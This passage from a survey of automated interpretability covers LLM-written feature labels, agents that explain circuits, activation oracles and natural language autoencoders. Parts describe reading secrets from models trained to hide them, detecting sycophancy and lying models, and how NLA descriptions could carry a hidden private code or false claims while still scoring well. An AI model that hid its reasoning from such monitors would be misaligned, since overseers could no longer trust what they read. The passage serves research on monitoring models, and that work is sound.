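*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares labels made from different evidence. The usual evidence is a set of texts that strongly activate the feature. One alternative multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. Another amplifies the feature while the model processes a few texts, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, wrote all the labels.

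Each label was tested on how well it predicted what activates the feature and how the feature affects output. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the subject model wrote one set of texts with the feature turned up and one set for each of two random features turned up in the same way. A judge model then had to pick the set that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

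Labels made from activating texts usually won the input test, and labels made from output tokens usually won the output test, often by wide margins. Combining the evidence gave the best results overall, and on Gemma 2 the combinations improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. For example, one feature in the paper is active on sentences about business competition and pushes the model towards the concept of war. Neither description is a good label alone, but together they describe phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The explainer was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the evidence the researchers gave it.

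Transluce, an interpretability company, generated several labels for each neuron from texts that activated it and kept the label with the best simulation score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that these labels passed the input test 89.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for labels from a single attempt. They still did worse than the output-based labels on the output test, so choosing among many labels helps only with the property used to choose them.

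### Comparing weak and strong explainers

Paulo and colleagues gave the same labelling job to two sizes of Llama 3.1 (an open model from Meta), to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to people. These are the median scores:

| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| People | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
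| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

Labels improved when the model writing them went from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Switching from the 70-billion-parameter model to Claude made almost no difference, although the team had tuned its prompts for Llama. Labels written by people scored no better than the larger models' labels on the two tests that take little compute, but they scored clearly better on simulation, at least for the 100 features that people labelled.

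The tests may be partly responsible for the plateau. When Claude replaced Llama 70B as the scorer, the median simulation score rose from 0.29 to 0.33, a bigger change than the team got by having Claude write the labels. A weak scorer may be unable to use the finer distinctions in a good label.

A more recent paper, *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found larger differences. It compared labels by GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, taken from the public feature library Neuronpedia, with labels from explainers that the team had trained, with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives the averages, in per cent, over two layers in each of three subject models. "Generation" measures whether texts that another model writes from the label activate the feature. The other columns are input and output tests of the kind Gur-Arieh and colleagues used.

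| Explainer | Generation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 68.2 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5 | 40.5 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| Trained explainers | 48.6 | 73.5 | 67.1 |

The two stronger commercial models clearly beat GPT-4o mini on the generation and input tests, so capability still makes a difference. On the output test they scored only about three points higher, likely because texts that activate a feature contain little information about its effects, which limits what even a stronger model can infer. But He and colleagues did not generate these labels themselves under matched conditions, so some of the differences could come from the examples or prompts used to produce the labels.

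The small trained explainers did best on all three averages. They do not read example texts at all. He and colleagues insert the feature's direction into the explainer's own activations, and the explainer puts it into words. (Models trained to read activations in this way have uses well beyond labelling.)

The training starts with GPT-4o mini's labels. The explainer then writes several candidate labels for each new feature, another language model writes texts to fit each candidate, and the subject model runs on those texts. The candidate whose texts activate the feature most becomes the preferred answer, and a plausible-sounding candidate whose texts activate it less becomes the rejected answer. After training on these pairs, the improved explainer produces a new set of pairs for a second round.

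The difference can be large for individual features. GPT-4o mini described one feature as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text written from that label did not activate the feature at all. The trained explainer identified the feature as references to the programming language Dart, and a text written from that label activated it strongly.

This is bootstrapping on a small scale, because each version of the explainer helps to train a better one. Nobody has to trust the explainer, since the reward comes from the subject model's activations. But the reward uses only the highest activation that a label's texts produce, so a label that describes only a small part of what the feature responds to can earn the full reward. The generation test also resembles the training objective, which probably inflates the trained explainers' scores. Their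 lead on the output test is stronger evidence because they were not trained for it.

People no longer clearly write better labels than models do. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a version of Gemma outscored human users at labelling image features, even though it worked from captions while the users saw the pictures. That test covered only two features. Atkinson and Feucht describe a better test of an earlier system, MAIA, in which GPT-4V, a model that can read images, runs its own experiments to label image neurons. MAIA's developers built artificial neurons whose meanings they knew, and human judges slightly preferred MAIA's labels to those written by people.

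### Revising a label by experiment

OpenAI's labels improved with revision, which suggested that explainers should test and revise their first attempts. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Javier Ferrando, describes a system called InterpAgent that does this for features. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them all through the subject model, and scores the label on seven measures. It then revises the label where it scored worst, up to four times.

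One feature's first label was about "knowledge and understanding" in discussions of technology. Texts written to fit that label activated the feature no more than the controls did. After two revisions, the label described informal French in discussions of technology, and the average activation on matching texts was 2.5 standard deviations above the controls.

The developers report that one of the revised labels ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They take this as evidence that revision works, and works better with stronger models.

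The first conclusion does not follow. There are four revisions for each original, so if all five labels were equally good, a revision would score highest 80% of the time. Gemini and Claude are at about that level, though Claude's figure is based on only 60 features. GPT-4o mini is below it, which suggests that its typical revision was worse than the original label. The figures suggest that stronger models are better at revising, since their revisions did at least about as well as the originals. Even if revisions are no better on average, picking the best of five labels may be worthwhile if the measures can identify the best one.

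Twenty-four texts per label may not always be enough for that. Two later revisions of the French feature's label had almost the same wording, but the texts for one activated the feature 1.4 standard deviations more than the controls did, while the texts for the other activated it 0.7 less. This difference looks like the noise that van der Ben and colleagues measured.

InterpAgent also reports when a feature seems to have no single meaning, which is more useful than confidently choosing one label. For one feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" both remained plausible after every round of testing.

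### What limits the quality of labels now?

The results so far suggest three possible limits on label quality: the explainer's capability, the evidence it sees, and the neuron or feature it has to label. Paulo and colleagues varied all three in one setting.

Giving the explainer 40 example texts instead of 10 raised the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, and using 60 brought no further gain. Drawing examples from the feature's whole range of activation instead of only the strongest raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.77. These median gains are small, but scores for some individual features rose or fell much more. For one feature, the strongest examples led to the label "the concept of a buffer", which scored 0.80. Examples from the whole range also included "buff" and "Buffy", and the resulting label scored 0.95. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a label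 about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while examples from the whole range led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57. An explainer that can select its own examples would not have to use the same sampling rule for every feature.

Scores depended most on whether the labels described features or neurons. With Llama 70B as both explainer and scorer, labels for features from Llama 3.1 8B's largest autoencoder had a median detection score of 0.83. Labels for the model's neurons scored 0.53, barely above the 0.51 for random labels. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 0.74 for features and at most 0.59 for neurons. Replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B as the explainer raised the score by 0.04.

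OpenAI's researchers found something similar in 2023 when they searched layer 10 of GPT-2 XL for directions that were easy to explain. The average score was 0.718 for these directions, compared with 0.147 for neurons. But they adjusted each direction to fit its label, so this result may exaggerate how much of the network such directions account for.

The main limit on labels for single neurons in ordinary models was the neurons themselves, so a stronger explainer would not have fixed it. Sparse autoencoders have eased that limit but not removed it. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* found that its autoencoders reconstructed activations well, but their features remained rather hard to interpret.

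For autoencoder features, the information an explainer is given now seems to matter more than its capability, once it is about as capable as Llama 70B. Adding evidence about outputs improved labels even with the same explainer, and small explainers with direct access to the feature and feedback from the subject model beat GPT-5. OpenAI's expectation that smarter assistants would find better explanations has come true only in part, because capability helped a good deal at the lower end but less after that.

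This conclusion is less certain than the one about neurons, because it depends on tests that may miss the advantages of a better label. Testing explainers on features with known meanings would help settle it. Atkinson and Feucht describe an experiment in which researchers built artificial detectors for known concepts in text, and a language model recovered the right description for 88% of them. Repeating that test on harder concepts, with explainers of several strengths, would show whether the labels have stopped improving or the current scores fail to detect the improvement.

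## Can AI agents explain how a circuit works?

The explainers that wrote labels mostly worked from examples researchers picked for them. Explaining a circuit takes experiments to establish what each component contributes to the answer. Researchers therefore give a language model tools for running experiments and let it decide which ones to run. They call such a system an interpretability agent.

### Agents that design their own tests

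*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of this ability, built from more than 2,000 small functions whose rules the researchers knew. One function returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. The agent can't see the rule. It might try Japan, Mexico and Peru, and only Peru would reveal the exception. Other functions imitate neurons. Gordon (2024), in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, describes one that responds to ground transport. An agent might try "tree", "happiness" and "car", notice that "car" gets the highest value, and then try planes and boats to see how broad the concept is.

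The best agent did better than methods that work from fixed examples, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It usually got the general behaviour right but missed exceptions and noisy regions. Tamar Rott Shaham, a lead author, told Gordon that the agents probably took too few samples in those places. Giving them relevant inputs at the start made their descriptions much more accurate, so part of their problem was choosing what to test.

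The same group then built MAIA, the GPT-4V system for labelling image neurons (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*). MAIA has tools to find the images that activate a neuron most, generate new images and edit existing ones. If a neuron seems to respond to bow ties, for example, MAIA can generate images of a pet and a child each wearing one and compare the activations. Its descriptions of neurons in three vision models often predicted activations about as well as descriptions by human experts with the same tools.

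MAIA still needed people to steer it because it was prone to confirmation bias and drew conclusions from small samples. One of its tools reduces this bias by having a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe what a set of images has in common without being given the current hypothesis.

### An agent on six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues gave an agent the harder job of explaining the components of circuits in language models. They used six circuits that other researchers had already analysed, so they could compare the agent's explanations with the published ones. Those researchers had grouped together components that do the same job.

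| Task | Subject model | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Mary and John | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Giving a war an end year later than its start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Completing a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Naming the colour of an object | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recalling which object is in a box | Llama 7B | 64 heads | 4 |

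(MLP layers are the ones that hold the neurons.)

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. It gets 20 example prompts and works on one component at a time. In each round it reads the latest results, writes a few hypotheses, and chooses experiments to distinguish between them. One tool shows which tokens an attention head attends to. Another, the logit lens, treats a component's output as if it were the model's final activation and lists the tokens it would make most likely. The agent can also run activation patching on pairs of prompts it writes itself. Once it has described every component, Claude sorts them into groups by their descriptions, without running more experiments.

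In one run, the agent studied head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the three name movers in the Mary-and-John circuit. In the first results, the head attended strongly to the person who was not giving anything. To test whether this depended on giving, the agent tried other verbs, as in "Emma listened to". It also swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name.

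This is close to the published account, but it attributes too much to the head. Wang and colleagues had traced the choice of person to earlier heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. An agent that studies each component on its own can easily make this mistake, because the effects of the earlier heads show up in the component it is studying.

Haklay and colleagues scored the explanations in three ways, the first two with GPT-5 as a judge.

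- *Component functionality accuracy* is the share of components whose description GPT-5 matches to the published description of the right group.
- *Cluster functionality accuracy* applies the same test to the agent's description of each group. It counts the share of the group's components that belong under the published description GPT-5 chose, and averages over groups.
- *Component assignment accuracy* ignores the descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that they overlap as much as possible, and counts the share of components in matching groups. If the agent's groups are {A, B, C, D} and {E, F} and the published ones are {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, the score is five out of six.

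The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total, about 14 per component in each run. Its scores were fairly high, but it did not consistently match the published analyses. The one-shot system, in which Claude reads a fixed set of results once, did about as well, so letting the agent choose its own experiments brought no consistent gain.

### Why the comparison may mislead

The scores may be too crude to show a gain. The judge only has to pick the closest of a few published descriptions, so a description can be wrong in its details and still match. In the war circuit, one group contains all the attention heads and the other all the MLP layers, so a component's type reveals its group. The scores also don't reflect whether an explanation was tested on new kinds of sentence, which the agent did and the one-shot system could not.

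Some of the published answers are doubtful too. One is the label "previous-token head" for head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, which the team checked because the agent's experiments did not fit it. The scoring rules count that disagreement against the agent. In the box circuit, the published analysis describes 40 heads as fetching the object from the box in question. When Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 prompts, only 12 attended most to the correct object at least half the time, and one did so in 2% of cases. A prompt has many tokens, so even 30% would be well above chance, but the description clearly fits some heads badly.

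Some of Claude's answers may also have come from its training data. When the team asked it about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it experimental results or web access, it listed, by layer and number, all three name movers and all four of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. However, Claude's explanations contained little sign of recall. Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, and it got some components wrong.

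Besides recalling a memorised answer, an agent can guess one without analysing the circuit. Claude did not recognise the box circuit, but from a single example it guessed an algorithm much like the published one. Researchers have published circuits for only a few behaviours, most of them simple, so an informed guess has a good chance of being close.

To see how much Claude relied on the experiments, the team mixed noise into the results of the Mary-and-John experiments:

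(1 − α) × real result + α × randomly shuffled result.

Both systems did much worse once α passed 0.7, so Claude was not simply reciting from memory. Below that level, the noise made little difference. Claude could have filled the gaps from memory, but the real pattern could also have survived the noise. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the right name. At α = 0.6, the name keeps 0.32 and some random token gets 0.48. If the random token changes from prompt to prompt, the right name is still the only one that consistently gets high attention across prompts.

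### Swapping heads that should do the same job

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. An attention head has one set of weights (KQ) that determines which tokens it attends to, and another (OV) that determines what information it passes on. The team swapped each set separately and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. The distance between two heads is

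dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between the probabilities before and after a swap.

A silhouette score turns these distances into a grade for a grouping. If *a* is a head's average distance to the rest of its group, and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head scores (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). A head at distance 0.1 from its own group and 0.3 from the next scores 0.67. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. These are the averages over all heads, with the two systems' scores also averaged over runs:

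| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random groups everywhere, so they found some real structure. But the agent again has no consistent lead over the one-shot system, which makes it harder to attribute the earlier tie to faulty or memorised published answers.

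The swap test scores only the grouping, so an agent could put the right heads together, describe them wrongly and still score well. The published groups also score far below the maximum of 1, which could mean that either the groups or the measure is rough. For example, the measure may miss that two heads in different layers do the same job if their activations are in different formats, because swapping their weights would disrupt both. Still, on four of the five circuits, groupings with better scores tended to agree more with the published ones.

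### Circuits with known answers

Researchers can also avoid memorised and doubtful answers by building circuits whose workings are known from the start. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 such circuits from an earlier collection called InterpBench.

Each circuit starts as a short program in RASP, a programming language whose operations match what a transformer (the type of network behind language models) can do. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into a transformer's weights, so we know which component computes which variable. The compiled weights look nothing like those of a trained network, so InterpBench trains a second network to imitate the first. The training aligns each component in the circuit with its counterpart in the compiled network and penalises any contribution from components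 outside the circuit. The second network has fairly natural weights, and the role of each component in its circuit is known.

Khan and colleagues traced each of the 163 components back to its variable in the program. For each component, they wrote a short note on what it does and assigned one of five tags, such as "indicator" for a component that detects a property of a token. They left out InterpBench's two Mary-and-John circuits because models might have memorized the published analysis.

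Their agent, HyVE, starts on each component by observing its activations and attention without changing anything. Then it proposes a hypothesis and designs an intervention that could refute it. If the hypothesis fails, HyVE tries another, up to three in all. It sees the list of tags only after it has finished with every component, so that the tags don't influence its hypotheses.

One of the circuits computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input *c*, *x*, *a* produces 0, 1/2, 1/3. Its two components are an MLP layer that detects whether each token is "x" and an attention head that averages the results.

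With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, HyVE began by comparing the MLP layer's outputs for different tokens. The output for "x" differed from the others by about 2.65, while the others differed from one another by at most 0.07, so HyVE hypothesised that the layer detects "x". To test this, it replaced the layer's output at an "x" with its output at another token, and then did the reverse. The circuit's answers shifted by 97% and 99% of the amount expected if the token itself had changed. HyVE correctly tagged the layer as an indicator.

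HyVE did less well on the attention head. It correctly described the head as computing the running fraction, but wrongly claimed that the head attends mainly to the "x" tokens. The head attends equally to every token so far. For the sequence *c*, *x*, *a*, it averages 0, 1 and 0 to get 1/3, and if it attended mainly to the "x", the answer would be too high. HyVE had planned to replace the head's output with its average value and see whether the answers got worse. That test can show that the head matters, but not which tokens it attends to.

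### Where the agents failed

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Two judge models scored each description of a component as wrong, partly right or right, and the team kept the lower of the two scores and rescaled it to a range of 0 to 1. The judges also assessed whether HyVE had identified what the whole circuit does. The last column gives the share of HyVE's programs that ran without an error.

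| Language model | Tag accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. Two of the tags apply only to attention heads and the other three only to MLP layers. Someone who always chose the most common tag for the component's type would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%.

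Task accuracy is not strong evidence of understanding either, because HyVE also sees five input-output examples. The team gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code matched HyVE's task accuracy on them, although it ran a causal intervention for only 15 and never loaded the model for four. Barez and colleagues point out that an explanation based only on behaviour can be useful if it predicts what the model does on new inputs. But it doesn't explain the mechanism. The description score is the best measure of how well the agents explain the mechanism, and even with the top score of 0.59, many descriptions were wrong or partly wrong.

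The agents were better at forming hypotheses than at planning and running experiments to test them. The team rated a sample of 17 components by hand and found that each of the three commercial models formed hypotheses that followed from its observations in all but one case. The raters also scored how well each planned experiment tested its hypothesis, on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41 and Claude 1.24, but the raters often disagreed about these scores, so small differences mean little. GPT-5.4 had the best plans, but almost half of its programs failed to run, often because of ordinary bugs such as lists of numbers with the wrong dimensions. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments tested the hypotheses less well.

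Better software tools could probably fix many of the coding errors. Weak experiments are a more serious problem for bootstrapping, because the agent decides whether its own hypothesis has passed. If it runs a test that the hypothesis could hardly fail, it will report the explanation as confirmed, and people will have to read the plan to notice the weak test. Validation also helped less than one might expect. When the team removed that stage, description quality fell by 0.07 for Claude, 0.06 for Gemini and 0.01 for the other two models.

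The work was cheap, at least. Claude cost $1.76 per circuit, or about 90 cents per component, and Gemini cost $0.40 per circuit.

### A circuit in a real language model

Khan and colleagues also tested HyVE on a circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers, as in "A+B+C=". Its discoverers published it after the commercial models' reported training cutoffs, so those models are unlikely to have memorised it. Llama 3 8B was not designed to contain circuits with known explanations, so the team used experiments to determine reference roles for ten components. Three people rated HyVE's descriptions.

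| Language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Four of the ten components were included partly to test whether agents would be misled. Under the logit lens, they appear to write the answer, but the model performs almost as well without them. The last MLP layer has the strongest answer signal of the three in the set, yet removing it lowers the model's accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Gemini often took such signals as proof that the model relied on a component. It had written the best descriptions of the artificial circuits, so a high score on those may not carry over to real models, although one circuit is too few to be sure.

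A failed test led Claude to revise its explanation of one attention head. The head attends mostly to the third number, and Claude first hypothesised that it was the main route for carrying that number forward. But removing the head did not affect accuracy. Claude then proposed that it was a backup, and tested this by removing it together with two other heads that carry the same number. Accuracy fell much further than when only those two were removed.

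### What the agents did not have to do

Both teams gave their agents a list of the circuit's components. Such lists can be incomplete, as the published Mary-and-John circuit was. An agent that only explains the listed components will not discover any that are missing.

*S^3martCirc* (2026) proposes a method for finding circuits that alternates between discovering components and explaining them, and argues that the two should not be separate steps. Knowing what a component does is evidence about whether it belongs in the circuit, and knowing that it belongs narrows down what it could be doing. On this view, giving agents a finished list of components makes their task easier but also removes a chance to correct mistakes in the list.

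The circuits were also small. Those in Khan and colleagues' benchmark have fewer than two components on average and ten at most. Haklay and colleagues' largest circuit has 64, but their agent examined the components one at a time and never had to test how they work together. HyVE describes how information flows through each circuit, but Khan and colleagues did not score these descriptions, which become more important as circuits grow.

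## Can a model be trained to read another model's activations?

Interpretability agents learn about a component by running experiments on it. An activation reader takes a shorter route. It is a language model that receives another model's activations as input and describes them in words. He and colleagues' small explainers did this for single features. Other readers accept any activation that the subject model computes. Most of them start as copies of the subject model. (Whether a copy reads better than a different model would is a separate question.)

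### From patched prompts to activation oracles

The first methods for using a model to read activations required no training. Patchscopes, by Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues, and SelfIE, by Haozhe Chen and colleagues (both 2024), insert an activation from a model into a second prompt. For example, after a model processes "the largest city in Texas", researchers could copy the activation at the last word into the prompt "Tell me about X", in place of X, and let the model continue. If it writes about Houston, the activation probably contained information about Houston.

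LatentQA, by Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt, also from 2024, added training. Its data came from conversations in which the assistant received instructions before the user wrote (a system prompt), for example to behave like a pirate. The reader received activations from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The system prompt determined the right answer, so the researchers could train the reader to give it.

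Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training to see whether a reader could answer questions unlike any it had practised. They combined LatentQA's questions with yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive, and with a third task in which the reader predicts the tokens just before or after the activations. The third task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Each question contains a placeholder for every activation. After the reader's second layer, the researchers add the activation *v* to the placeholder's own activation *h*, scaled to the same length:

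*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖.

Researchers tested these activation oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. In the Taboo test, each of 20 models gives hints about a word such as "moon" but never states it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another test, the model follows coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for earlier tools. Its training data included no activations from fine-tuned models. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did worse than a method that doesn't use the model's internals and instead has the model write the user's next message, starting from words like "The secret is".

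### Reading the activation or recovering the text?

Suppose a user mentions being a nurse, and an oracle with access only to the activations correctly reports the user's job. The oracle may have recovered the word "nurse" from the activations and answered from that. This is called text inversion, and it makes an oracle look better than it is, because whoever runs the oracle already has the text and is reading activations to learn what the text does not reveal.

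*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested for this by having a separate model recover the input text from the activation and the reader answer from the recovered text alone. The reader did as well as it had with the activation on half of the Patchscopes tasks, and the input text partly explained its performance on the other half.

One way around the problem is to ask about facts that are in the subject model's weights but not in the prompt, such as the Taboo words. Another test, PersonaQA, uses models fine-tuned on invented biographies of 100 fictional people. The subject model is given only the prompt "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle might be asked what her favourite food is. On the open models, Karvonen and colleagues got about 5% of such answers right with an untrained reader and about 14% with their full training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the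 oracle reached 35%. The fine-tuned open models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these facts correctly. The oracles therefore extract some information that is not in the text, but not much of it.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. Their oracle was barely better than chance at predicting which of two answers the subject model was about to give, with an AUC of 0.55 (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing). When asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem before the subject model had written it, the oracle made up numbers. They also tried oracles on Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive topics, and found that the oracle answered more readily without any activations. It was built from the same model,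 so it already contained the censored facts and did not have to read them from the activations.

Some of the criticism was about measurement. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that some oracles answer "No" to almost every yes-or-no question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was right 50% of the time, but its AUC was 0.83. It tended to give "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases, but the probability was still too low for it to answer "Yes".

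The same team also tried to improve the training data. They thought the answers to LatentQA's questions were often hard to find in the activations, so training on them rewarded guessing. To make new questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the subject model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The new questions raised the score on the team's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Reading several layers at once, training on the subject model's own writing and injecting activations more strongly raised it to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues still call the gain in capability marginal and report that the oracles' answers are much less vague than before but often made up.

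Repeated sampling helps users decide which answers to believe. On the Taboo test, 46.6% of single answers were right. When at least eight of ten samples agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time, but fewer than one case in five reached that level of agreement. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence and also found that agreement between samples worked best for free-text answers.

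### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle can learn only from questions whose answers researchers already know. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method without this restriction, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA turns an activation into text and the text back into an activation, and training rewards it when the second activation is close to the first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes NLAs built for three Claude models.

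An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the subject model. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* in place of one word of a fixed prompt and writes a description *z*, which is a few short paragraphs long. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that *h* came from, reads *z* and produces an estimate *ĥ* of *h*. Training minimises the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

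The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It compares this error with the error of always guessing the average activation *h̄*:

FVE = 1 − average ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / average ‖*h* − *h̄*‖².

If the only two activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), each squared error is 0.32, and the FVE is 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36. If it returns (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), each squared error falls to 0.125, and the FVE rises to 0.75.

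These two values are close to what the Claude NLAs achieved before and after the main training. An exact copy of the subject model writes nonsense when used as a verbaliser, because it has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word. So the researchers begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

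Then the two parts train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser's output is a sequence of chosen words, and gradients can't pass back through those choices, so the researchers train it with reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, each gets the reward −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², and training makes descriptions with rewards above the group's average more likely. In the example above, a description that led to an error of 0.125 would become more likely relative to one that led to 0.32. By the end of training, the Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

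### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two parts could develop a private code. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions did become garbled while the FVE went up. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from its style have kept the text in English so far. To check for codes hidden in readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

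The loss doesn't require that meaning to be true, either. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description with two halves. The first half lists words associated with the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second adds the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new words changed the reconstructed activation. In their terms, the description has to identify the activation but doesn't have to explain what it does.

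*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment on this distinction. The true account of an activation beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims in only 56% to 64% of comparisons.

A more drastic test comes from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which used Anthropic's method to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For one NLA, the researchers told Claude to fill the warm-start summaries with false statements. For example, the summary of a text about Latin American textile art placed the craft's origins in Portuguese fishing villages. After the warm start, this NLA had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the normal one. After reinforcement learning, it had almost caught up, at 0.68 compared with 0.70. But Claude, acting as judge, rated 99.3%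 of its claims as wrong.

The normal NLA's share of correct claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly, and an NLA trained to describe little beyond the end of the text still reached 0.67. Training does remove useless text. When Claude ended every summary with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared in fewer than 100 training steps. But false statements can remain because they may still help the reconstructor find the right activation.

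The experiment used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, but it shows that an NLA can have a high FVE even when its descriptions are almost completely false. Anyone relying on the descriptions therefore needs other evidence that they are true.

### What the descriptions revealed about Claude

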